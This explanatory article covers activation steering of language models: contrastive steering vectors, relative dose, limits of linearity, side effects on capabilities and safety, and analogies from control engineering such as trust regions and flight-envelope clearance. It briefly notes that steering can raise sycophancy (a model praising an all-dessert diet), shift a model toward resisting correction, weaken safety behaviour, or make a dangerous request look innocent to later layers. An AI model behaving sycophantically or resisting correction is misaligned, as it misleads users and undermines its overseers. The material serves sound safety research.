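# How far activation steering of language models can be trusted, and how to show it

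## What activation steering is and what it means to stay in range

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The usual edit adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state, which researchers have matched beforehand to some behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. The addition takes almost no extra computation, and whoever operates the model can turn it up, down or off. The hard part is choosing how strong to make it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that the behaviour never appears if the strength is too low, and that the model stops working properly if it is too high. People would like to trust the steered model within some range between these extremes, but finding that range requires a unit for the strength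 and a definition of trust.

### How a transformer produces the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture that *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) summarizes. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

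A layer adds to a token's vector and never replaces it. If h is the vector as it enters, the layer makes two additions in turn:

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Attn is attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard length before either step uses it. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer.

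After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit zᵢ, for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The gap between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, the log-odds. With only two candidate answers, a gap of 0 gives the first one a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each further step here adds less probability than the one before, so a proportional effect is easier to see in log-odds than in percentages. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so an edit that changes one token also changes the text that all later tokens depend on.

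### Building a steering vector and adding it

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, the method that much of the later work builds on. Its predecessor, Activation Addition, took the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts. It worked for some behaviours but not others, and its inventors had tried it only on GPT-2-XL. Contrastive activation addition averages the difference over hundreds of pairs instead.

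Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers attached. One such question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no. The researchers run both copies through the model, record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all N questions:

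v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Wording, topic and anything else the two copies share should cancel, leaving the steering vector v, here a direction that separates accepting correction from resisting it. To steer, they add αv at every token position after the user's prompt, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α steers away from the behaviour. In one of their examples, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, Llama 2 7B praises the idea, but at α = −2 it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar and fat.

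On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B gave the answer accepting correction an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. But the sycophancy score, which was 0.63 without steering, fell under both signs of α, to 0.60 and 0.56.

How well unwanted features cancel depends on how well the examples are paired. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A vector made from plain averages then pointed close to the topic direction (a cosine of 0.849, where 1 means identical directions), and its score on a steering benchmark fell by 46%. Increasing α strengthens everything in the vector, including any unwanted features.

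### Why raw strength misleads, and the relative dose

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector it multiplies and the length of the activation being steered. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model they tested, because each layer adds to the existing activation. The pattern differed even between models of the same family. Xenos and colleagues point out that the same α can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

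Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how far this can mislead a study. They steered five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, toward concepts such as Paris. At a fixed layer and a fixed raw coefficient, larger models looked steadily easier to steer. But the same coefficient moved the residual stream by 0.12 to 0.27 of its length, depending on the model, with no orderly relation to model size. When they set the push as a fraction of activation length, and chose layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant. The slope was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which still leaves room for a moderate real trend. The apparent trend depended on raw units, a particular scoring rule, and a fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of these removed it.

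The remedy is a relative dose, which Raj writes as η:

η = |α| × (length of v) / r

Here r is the average length of unsteered activations at the steered layer. If the steering vector has length 4 and α is 2, steering adds a vector of length 8. At a layer where r is 40, η = 8/40 = 0.2. The same addition gives η = 0.05 at a later layer where r is 160, and η = 0.8 at an early layer where r is 10.

At η = 0.2, adding a vector at right angles to the activation increases its length only from 40 to √(40² + 8²), about 40.8, but turns it by 11 degrees. At η = 1 the turn would be 45 degrees. The change in direction probably matters more than the change in length, because attention and the MLP both take a rescaled copy of the activation as input. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) supports this with simple classifiers trained to recognise concepts from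 activations. The classifiers did about as well on direction alone as on the full activation, and hardly better than chance on length alone.

Dividing by a typical length makes sense only if the activations at a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, past the first three layers, the standard deviation of these lengths was at most 8.5% of the mean in its four main models and at most 14.6% across eight models. With a spread of 8.5%, a nominal dose of 0.2 is about 0.18 to 0.22 for most tokens, which is close enough for most purposes. But *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports much wider variation in Google's Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen. Xenos and colleagues avoid the average and scale each push to the length of the activation that receives it.

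The same relative dose can still have different effects depending on the layer and the vector. Raj held η at 0.20 at seven depths in four models and measured how much other behaviours shifted when one was steered. The average shift in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the layers, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Random vectors of the same length as the learned ones left the target behaviour almost unchanged. The relative dose puts experiments on a common scale, but a value of η that is safe for one vector, layer and model may not be safe for another.

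### Four claims behind "in range"

People who call a steered model "in range" may mean that the effect is proportional to the steering strength, that the edited activation still resembles natural ones, that the model's other abilities survive, or that its safety behaviour survives. Each can fail while the others hold, so it matters which of them a proof, experiment or company report on steering addresses. An operating range is the set of strengths, layers, inputs and model versions for which someone has shown stated claims to hold, so it is also of little use unless those claims are specified.

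If steering is proportional, doubling α doubles the effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a common measurement. It steers a test set at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plots the average logit gap between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not, and takes the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The slope alone is weak evidence, because one can fit a line to a curve and because an average can rise while some inputs move the other way. The paper therefore also measures the share of inputs that steering pushes in the wrong direction. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests larger strengths. Near zero, the log-odds of the target concept rise linearly with strength, and this region is the linear range. Beyond it, the curve bends and finally flattens.

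Raj reports a case where the effect of steering was not proportional to its strength, even though the strengths used had passed a screen for lost abilities. In blinded ratings of free-text answers, hallucination scored 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4 without steering and about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, although subtracting it should have lowered the score.

Natural activations are those a model produces on ordinary inputs when nobody edits them. Training fitted the model's later layers to such activations, so we have little reason to expect those layers to work well on others. Xu and colleagues build this idea into a formula in which the model decodes an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from the natural region. Their curves fit most of the data closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation. But they fitted the curves to the model's outputs and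 did not measure the distance from the natural region, so the fit makes the explanation plausible without confirming it.

Edits can easily move activations outside the region they naturally occupy. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this in two dimensions. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2 × r from the centre, well outside the disc. In real models, they found that three common kinds of edit, including adding a mean difference, moved activations outside the natural region even when the model behaved as intended.

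A departure is harmless if the next weight matrix W sends the added part v to zero, because then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream of W changes. Grant and colleagues call other departures "pernicious" because they activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. The model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason, or untested behaviour may change.

An edit's distance from natural activations at the edited layer does not show whether it worked through the right mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models, so they knew which edits depended on those pathways. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the edits that worked through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where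 0.5 is chance. Edits that worked through the wrong mechanism were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

Planted pathways are artificial, and Liu and Chen found almost no sign of such reliance in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successful edits in one grammar task depended on abnormal activity in later layers. The search that produced those edits was barred from using the genuine direction, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary steering. It does show that a check for natural activations must include layers after the one being edited.

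A claim that steering preserves a model's other abilities needs a list of tests and a capability budget, the largest loss of accuracy one accepts from steering. The budget limits losses only on the listed tests. Raj protected three tests, covering academic knowledge, science questions and everyday events, and chose steering strengths under a budget of 3 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems outside the list, the same settings lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average. That average is rough, because the sample had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a statistically clear loss.

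Steering can improve either a model's safety behaviour or its usefulness while harming the other. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) note in *SteeringSafety*, citing earlier work, that pushing refusal up makes a model refuse every prompt, including harmless ones, which leaves it safe in a narrow sense but useless. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that vectors built for harmless aims improved their target outputs but weakened the models' safety behaviour.

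Steering one safety behaviour can also worsen others. When Siu and colleagues steered one safety behaviour at a time and measured the rest, social behaviours such as uncritical agreement with the user worsened by up to 76%. Their standard procedure already discards settings that change the model's output on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount.

A steered activation can resemble natural activations and still be wrong for the request. For example, an edit could move the activation for a dangerous request to where activations for innocent requests normally lie. The result would be in range by any measure of distance, and the later layers would process it as they were trained to, even though it was the wrong input.

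## How control engineers bound the use of a linear model

Engineers routinely use linear models to control aircraft, engines and robots, although none of these machines is linear. A linear model is easy to analyse, and it is accurate near the condition it was built for. Control engineers have therefore developed several ways to work out how far they can rely on it. Users of activation steering face much the same question, because they expect doubling the strength to roughly double the effect.

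### What linearization leaves out

The state of a system, x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as an aircraft's speed, angles and rates of turn. An equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the rate at which each number changes. An operating point is a state where f is zero, so the system stays there unless something disturbs it. Engineers linearize the system about that point by replacing f(x) with the Jacobian, the matrix of f's first derivatives there, multiplied by the displacement from the point.

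Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses an example with only one number:

dx/dt = −x + x³

Close to x = 0 the cubic term is negligible, so the linear model is dx/dt = −x, in which every starting value decays to zero. At x = 0.1 the linear model gives a rate of −0.1, and the true rate is −0.099. At x = 0.5 the linear model gives −0.5, and the true rate is −0.375. At x = 1 the true rate is zero, so the state stays at 1. At x = 1.1 the true rate is +0.231, so the state moves away from zero, while the linear model still predicts a return.

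The linear model does not show this. If the cubic term is cx³, with c positive, the linear model is the same for every c, but the true system returns to zero only from values of |x| below 1/√c, which is 0.1 when c = 100 and 10 when c = 0.01. A proof that the linear model is stable shows that the true system returns from some neighbourhood of the operating point, but not how large that neighbourhood is. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas note in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode* that a stable nonlinear system, unlike a stable linear one, may not return from every starting state.

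A steering vector resembles a constant push more than a one-time disturbance. Adding a constant push d to the same example gives dx/dt = −x + x³ + d, and the linear model predicts that the state will settle at x = d. This is nearly right for d = 0.1, where the state settles at 0.101, but too low for d = 0.3, where it settles at 0.339. Once d exceeds about 0.385, the prediction fails abruptly, because there is no longer a resting point near zero and the state grows without limit.

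### The region of attraction

The region of attraction of an operating point is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to it. Engineers usually find it with a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling as the system moves, the state must approach the operating point. The total energy of a damped pendulum is nearly such a function, since friction reduces it until the pendulum hangs still.

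For the cubic system, V = x² works. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative when |x| is between 0 and 1, so every state between −1 and 1 returns to zero. States at 1 and −1 stay where they are, and states beyond them move farther away. The whole region of attraction is therefore the interval from −1 to 1, not including the endpoints.

When the state has more than one number, V may fall at the starting point but rise at a place the system reaches later. Engineers therefore look for a level ρ such that V falls everywhere in the set where V ≤ ρ, except at the operating point. As long as that set is bounded, a state that starts inside can't leave, because V would have to rise for the state to cross the edge.

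The method also works when the model is only partly known. Tedrake lets the coefficient of x³ lie anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5. The same V then falls for every coefficient in that range as long as |x| is below √(2/3), or about 0.82. The guaranteed bound on |x| drops from 1 to 0.82 because it has to hold for the worst coefficient.

### Estimating the region for larger systems

No formula gives an aircraft's region of attraction, so engineers estimate lower and upper bounds on it. To find the lower bound, Chakraborty and colleagues linearize the system and solve a matrix equation for a quadratic function V of the linear model. They then find the largest level ρ at which V still decreases under the full nonlinear equations. The resulting region is safe but usually orders of magnitude smaller than the upper bound, so they adjust V and ρ in turn until the region stops growing.

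The hard step is to show that V falls at every one of infinitely many points. When the equations are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming turns this into a calculation that a computer can do. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere. For example, x² − 4xy + 7y² is (x − 2y)² + 3y². To certify the region x² ≤ ρ for the cubic system, it is enough to find a multiplier λ, itself a sum of squares, that makes the following expression a sum of squares too:

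−dV/dt + λ(V − ρ)

Inside the region, V − ρ is zero or negative, so the second term can only lower the total. If the total is still not negative, then −dV/dt is not negative either, and V does not rise. Choosing λ = 2x² reduces the total to 2(1 − ρ)x². For any ρ below 1, this is a square and is positive away from zero, which proves that V falls everywhere in the region except at x = 0.

Chakraborty and colleagues find the upper bound by simulation. They start the system at random points on the surface of a large ellipsoid and run it forward. Whenever a run diverges, they shrink the ellipsoid by half a percent and try again. One diverging run proves that the region of attraction does not contain the whole ellipsoid, but a thousand runs that return don't prove that it does, because the next one might diverge.

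Both bounds have limits. Tedrake notes that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. A failed search for a Lyapunov function therefore does not show that a region is unsafe. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of variables. Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, calculate that a general polynomial of degree 8 in 8 variables needs a matrix with 495 rows, which was at or near the limit of the solvers they had.

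Without the equations, engineers can still estimate the region from recorded behaviour. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) does this for aircraft using only simulated trajectories. This is closer to the position of someone steering a language model, who can run it as often as they like but has no equation for how it behaves.

### Trust regions

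A region of attraction concerns where a system ends up. A trust region concerns where an approximate model predicts well. The idea comes from numerical optimization, where a program looks for the minimum of a complicated function f by minimizing a simpler model of it. Gould, Orban and colleagues (2005), in *Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters*, set out the basic algorithm:

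1. Build a model of f around the current point, usually from its first and second derivatives.
2. Find a step that lowers the model's value and is no longer than the current radius.
3. Compute f at the new point, and divide the actual decrease by the decrease that the model predicted.
4. If this ratio is below 0.25, reject the step and set the radius to half the step's length. If it is between 0.25 and 0.75, accept the step and keep the radius. If it is 0.75 or more, accept the step and enlarge the radius to twice the step's length, unless it is already larger.
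5. Repeat from the point now reached.

If the model predicts a decrease of 10 and f falls by 9, the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is 0.9 and the next step may be longer. If f falls by only 1, the program returns to the previous point and tries a shorter step.

The thresholds are conventions. Gould and colleagues tried 3,960 combinations of thresholds and resizing factors on 24 test problems. The method took 20.6 iterations on average with the standard values, 14.75 with the best combination and 47 with the worst. Every combination still solved every problem, because a bad step in optimization only wastes time. An overseer of a steered model can't assume the same, because a bad step may produce a harmful answer that a user reads before it can be withdrawn.

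The radius in this algorithm also applies only to the current point, and both change as the search goes on. Setting an operating range requires a fixed region around the unsteered model. Jaitly and Farzan (2026), in *Trusted Polytopic Action Sets for Fast Planning in Underactuated Systems*, compute something closer to this for robots. They linearize around one planned motion and consider many small changes to it. For each change, they compare the motion the linear model predicts with the motion the true equations give at every time step, and add up the squared differences. They trust the changes for which this sum stays below a user-chosen tolerance.

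Jaitly and Farzan sample changes at random to find the edge of the region. When one fails, they search along the line back to the planned motion for the point where the mismatch crosses the tolerance, and exclude everything beyond that point. The method requires only repeated evaluations of the system, so it is easy to imitate with a language model. Jaitly and Farzan call their region approximate, not certified, because points where the mismatch exceeds the tolerance can lie between the samples.

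The region can be asymmetrical. Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region*, study robot hands, where a finger can push an object but can't pull it. An ellipsoid centred on the current position is the wrong shape because it treats both directions alike. Steering can be asymmetrical too, as when Llama 2 13B's sycophancy score fell under both signs of α, so a limit tested for +α may not hold for −α.

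### Gain scheduling and its hazard

When one linear model can't cover all of a machine's operating conditions, engineers use several. Shamma and Athans (1991) describe the usual procedure in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*. A designer picks a set of operating points, linearizes the system at each, and designs a controller for each linear model. During operation, the software measures the current condition and blends the settings, or gains, of the nearest controllers. For an aircraft, the measured condition is typically dynamic pressure, which depends on air density and speed.

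Gain scheduling works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but Shamma and Athans point out that good designs at the individual operating points guarantee nothing about the overall system, not even stability. Engineers design for each point as if the operating condition were fixed, but it changes while the system runs.

*Gain Scheduling*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, reproduces an example from Shamma and Athans. The system behaves like a weight on a spring with little friction, and the spring's stiffness is 1 + 0.5θ, with θ between −1 and 1. The controller performs well at every constant θ, and the response is always the same. But the system becomes unstable when θ varies as cos(2t), because the stiffness then rises and falls at about twice the weight's natural frequency. This adds energy to the motion, much as a child does by pumping a playground swing. Tests at fixed values of θ could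 not reveal this instability.

Shamma and Athans also proved that a system stays stable when its conditions change slowly enough, if it is stable at every fixed condition and disturbances die away at or above the same minimum rate in all of them. In their proof, the permitted speed of change grows roughly with the square of that minimum rate.

Engineers had long followed the rule of thumb "schedule on a slow variable". *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies* (1992) traces the rule to basic properties of feedback and proposes reformulating the design to eventually remove the restriction. The survey *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) describes two main lines of work: one keeps the separate linearizations, and the other designs a single controller for a linear system whose parameters vary over time. The second can guarantee stability while conditions change, but Bernhardsson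 and Åström note that such guarantees are usually conservative.

Some steering rules act like gain schedules because they set α from a measurement of the current input or activation. That measurement can change completely from one token to the next, so it may not meet the slow-variable condition.

### Clearing a flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which an aircraft may fly. Before flight-control software enters service, engineers have to show that it is safe throughout the envelope. According to Seiler and colleagues, they start by choosing many trim conditions, which are states of steady flight, such as level flight at a given speed and altitude. At each one, they linearize the aircraft together with its controller and check how much error or delay the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. They then run many simulations of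 the full nonlinear equations from randomly chosen starting conditions, and leave flight tests until last because they are expensive.

This procedure can miss dangerous behavior, as it did with the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet. The Hornet's original control software passed the linear checks and the simulations, but several aircraft were lost in service to the "falling leaf", an out-of-control motion that arises from nonlinear effects. The engineers had not found the dangerous part of the state space. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that the aerodynamic model was not at fault, since a simulation of the same aircraft can reproduce the motion.

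The Navy and Boeing revised the software in 2001, and the new version suppressed the falling leaf in aggressive flight tests. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the two versions analytically. The classical stability margins were similar for both, so engineers could not tell from them that one version was much safer. More advanced linear methods favoured the revised version, and the region-of-attraction analysis showed a significant improvement. The procedure failed partly because its tests clustered around steady flight, far from the conditions in which the falling leaf occurs.

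Seiler and colleagues add that the standard procedure does not apply to adaptive controllers, which change their own settings during flight. The same difficulty affects steering that adjusts itself, but not steering with a fixed vector and strength.

### What carries over to steering

The table pairs each idea with its nearest counterpart in steering.

| Control engineering | Counterpart in steering | Weak point of the comparison |
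|---|---|---|
| Operating point | The unsteered activation for a given input | It differs for every input and token, and it is not a resting state |
| Linearization | The Jacobian of later layers, or the slope of a behaviour score against α | The slope is an average over inputs, some of which may respond the other way |
| Region of attraction | The pushes from which later layers or tokens bring the model back to normal | Steering is meant to have a lasting effect, so a full return would defeat it |
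| Trust region | The values of α for which predicted and measured effects agree within a tolerance | Agreement on the target behaviour does not cover other abilities or safety |
| Gain schedule | A rule that sets α from the current input or activation | Inputs can change abruptly from token to token |
| Flight envelope | The operating range | Nobody can chart the possible inputs as one charts speed and altitude |

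The trust region transfers most directly to steering because it needs only a prediction and a measurement. If the log-odds of a target answer rise by 1 per unit of α near zero, the linear model predicts a rise of 1 at α = 1 and 3 at α = 3. A measured rise of 0.9 at α = 1 gives a ratio of actual to predicted change of 0.9, so the linear model is still good there. A measured rise of 1.2 at α = 3 gives a ratio of only 0.4, and a user who requires at least 0.75 would have to use a smaller α. The same comparison can be made for each test in a capability budget, where the predicted change is zero and the budget is the tolerance.

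Stability theory fits less well, because it is unclear what should stand for time. If each layer is a time step, the system changes at every step, because each layer has its own weights, and it stops after a few dozen steps, so guarantees about long-run behavior mean little. The activation vector doesn't settle either, because its length keeps growing with depth. What Tedrake calls finite-time reachability fits better. It means that every state that starts in one set ends in another after a fixed time. A related tool, the barrier function, can be used to prove that a system never enters a region marked as failure, whether or not the system settles.

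If time means tokens, the process can run for thousands of steps, and each output becomes part of the next input, as in a feedback loop. But the state includes the activations of all earlier tokens, so it grows with the text. The model also picks each token from a list, so a tiny change in an activation can change which token it picks and alter the rest of the text. The smooth equations behind the Lyapunov argument do not describe such jumps. Researchers building controllers for language models must choose one of these meanings of time before they can prove anything.

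No agreed equation connects a language model's activations to behaviour such as sycophancy or honesty, even though the computation inside each layer is known exactly, unlike the airflow around an aircraft. Turning a proof about activations into a claim about behaviour therefore requires a classifier, a set of test questions or a human rater, each of which introduces its own errors.

The last difficulty is the size of language models. The F/A-18 model that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed has nine state variables, while a single activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. By the formula that Seiler and colleagues give, a general polynomial of degree 4 in that many variables would need a matrix with about 8.4 million rows, and a transformer's layers are not polynomials. Steering is easier to test in one respect, because once the vector and layer are fixed, the push varies only in its strength,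 α, which anyone can vary in small steps. But the inputs can be any text, and a test covers only those that somebody thought to include.

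## Mathematical analysis of small pushes

The derivatives of a model's output at α = 0 predict the effect of a small push. A Taylor expansion uses them to write the change in output as a sum of terms proportional to α, α², α³, and so on. A linear model of steering keeps only the first term. The later terms shrink faster as α approaches zero, so the linear model is accurate for small enough α, provided the slope at zero is not zero. The size of the later terms gives a rough idea of how large α can get before the linear model fails.

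### What the first two terms predict

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a first-order prediction in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their prediction assumes that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. They compared 14 steering directions for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment, pushing along each just hard enough to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. For the mean difference, this took a relative dose of 0.1 in Llama and Qwen but 0.01 in Gemma.

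Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept. For one truthfulness direction in Qwen, the predicted effect was 0.79 times that of the mean difference, and the measured effect was 0.80 times. For the corresponding direction in Gemma, the predicted ratio was 0.53 and the measured ratio was 1.07. A formula can therefore rank directions well and still be off by a factor of two on the size of an effect.

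Side effects follow a different rule. Researchers often measure them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Without steering it is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and the α² term comes first:

KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv, with F = JᵀCJ

J is the Jacobian of everything after the edited layer, and it converts a small push into changes in the logits. C depends only on the current token probabilities and converts changes in the logits into a change in the distribution. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tests this formula on 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, covering 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi deliberately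 used small pushes, so the test confirms the formula for those but does not show how large a push can be before the formula becomes inaccurate.

Doubling a small push therefore roughly doubles its intended effect but quadruples the disturbance to the model's other predictions. In Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker found that a relative dose of 0.1 caused about 100 times the side effect they wanted, so they used a dose ten times smaller. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use F to find the push that changes a concept by a set amount with the least disturbance. The formula holds only to second order, so they make large changes in several steps and recompute F as the activation moves. This takes too much computation in models with 8 billion parameters, so for those they keep the same Jacobian for all steps.

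### A radius from three derivatives

None of this tells a user where to stop. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026, proposes a formula that does. It concerns the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Suppose that at α = 0 the loss has slope g along the steering vector, curvature c (its second derivative) and third derivative t. Up to third order, steering changes the loss by

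gα + cα²/2 + tα³/6

The user picks a tolerance τ and requires the last two terms to be at most τ times the first. These two terms may have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the formula adds their absolute values to be safe. Dividing by α, which is positive, gives the condition

|c|α/2 + |t|α²/6 ≤ τ|g|

The left side grows with α, so the largest allowed strength is where the two sides are equal. Solving that quadratic equation gives the radius:

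α* = (√(9c² + 24τ|g||t|) − 3|c|) / (2|t|)

If t is zero, the radius is simply 2τ|g|/|c|.

With a slope of 1, a curvature of 4, a third derivative of 6 and a tolerance of 0.5, the square root is √216, about 14.70, so α* = (14.70 − 12)/12, or about 0.22. At that strength the linear term is 0.225, and the quadratic and cubic terms are 0.101 and 0.011, which add up to half the linear term. At α = 1 the three terms are 1, 2 and 1, so the loss changes by 4, while the linear model predicts a change of 1. If the third derivative were −6, the quadratic and cubic terms would together reach half the linear term at α = 0.29, but the formula would still give 0.22.

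The trust-region algorithm finds its radius by trial and error, while this formula needs only three derivatives, each taking about one pass of the software that computes gradients. But the formula leaves out every term after the third. A fourth derivative of 1,000 would add about 0.11 to the change in the example at α = 0.22, nearly doubling the corrections, and the formula's result would not reveal the error. Derivatives at one point also cannot certify a whole region, as *RealControlBench* (2026) notes about a related bound.

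The radius also depends on which output is measured. Suppose a model has only two possible tokens, both equally likely, and steering raises the log-odds of the correct one by exactly α. The log-odds are then linear at every strength, but the loss has slope −0.5, curvature 0.25 and third derivative zero at α = 0, so its radius is 2. The loss may therefore stop being approximately linear at a much lower strength than a behaviour measured in log-odds.

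### How well the radius predicts the end of the linear range

The post's author tested the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, two of which were not transformers. Using 120 inputs per model and directions found by seven methods, the author compared the predicted radius with the largest push that still had a linear effect in practice. In cases where the test could resolve a radius, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models.

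The formula thus has some predictive value in every model, but far too little to rely on a single prediction. It is also unclear how much the curvature and third derivative contribute. In Gemma, all three derivatives together predicted the measured radius better than the slope alone, but the author had too few samples to show the same in Pythia or Mamba. The author left out a ninth model, RWKV-7, because its computed curvature and third derivative were about 1,000 times larger than expected, probably due to how the software implements the model.

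At α = 1, the strength that papers commonly use, the effect failed the linearity test on 52% to 100% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median of 92%. The median was 89% when all the data from the eight models were included. The explanation that more of the vector produces proportionally more of the concept therefore usually does not hold at this strength, at least for the loss.

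These percentages refer to raw strength, so comparing them with other studies would require converting that strength to a relative dose. The tested models were small. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that simple linear models approximate the layer-by-layer response of larger language models better than that of smaller ones, so the linear range could be wider in the models that companies deploy.

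### Useful steering outside the radius

Besides using the formula to predict where linearity ends, the author tried using it to choose the steering strength on a task from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. The task is to make a model forget dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. The standard method finds features that are active on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and sets them to large negative values whenever they are active. To count as a success, the edited model must still correctly answer more than 99% of the unrelated questions it reliably answered before.

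The standard fixed strength removed the dangerous knowledge and stayed within the budget. It was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance tested and 53.7 times at the tightest. At every tolerance, setting the strength to the radius instead removed less of that knowledge and exceeded the budget. Much higher fixed strengths, at 25 to 430 times the radius, also exceeded the budget.

A push can therefore leave the linear range and still give useful control. To forget a subject, the model only has to stop answering correctly on that subject while still answering correctly on others. Its response doesn't have to be proportional to the push, and here a push far outside the radius worked. Staying inside the radius also did not protect the model's other knowledge, which is harder to explain. The result comes from one model, layer and set of features, so we can't tell from it how often either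 outcome occurs, but it is enough to rule out treating the radius as a general safety limit.

The formula did better in a test of personality traits. The author steered a chat model toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait, and compared strengths based on the radius with the strongest fixed multiplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the radius-based version on both effect and coherence for 37 of the 45 prompts. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, did so for 21. The comparison also favored the formula, because the strongest multiplier is the most likely to produce incoherent text. A fixed strength tuned for each trait would have been a harder test.

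### The steering Hessian

The radius uses the curvature along one vector for one input. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) study the curvature in many directions at once, averaged over inputs, in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They choose a target token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this token comes first in the answer. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the numbers in the steering vector.

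The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, a push of length 0.1 adds a second-order change of 0.5 to the loss along the first and 0.005 along the second. Azizi and colleagues call a direction sharp if its eigenvalue is large in absolute value and flat if it is small.

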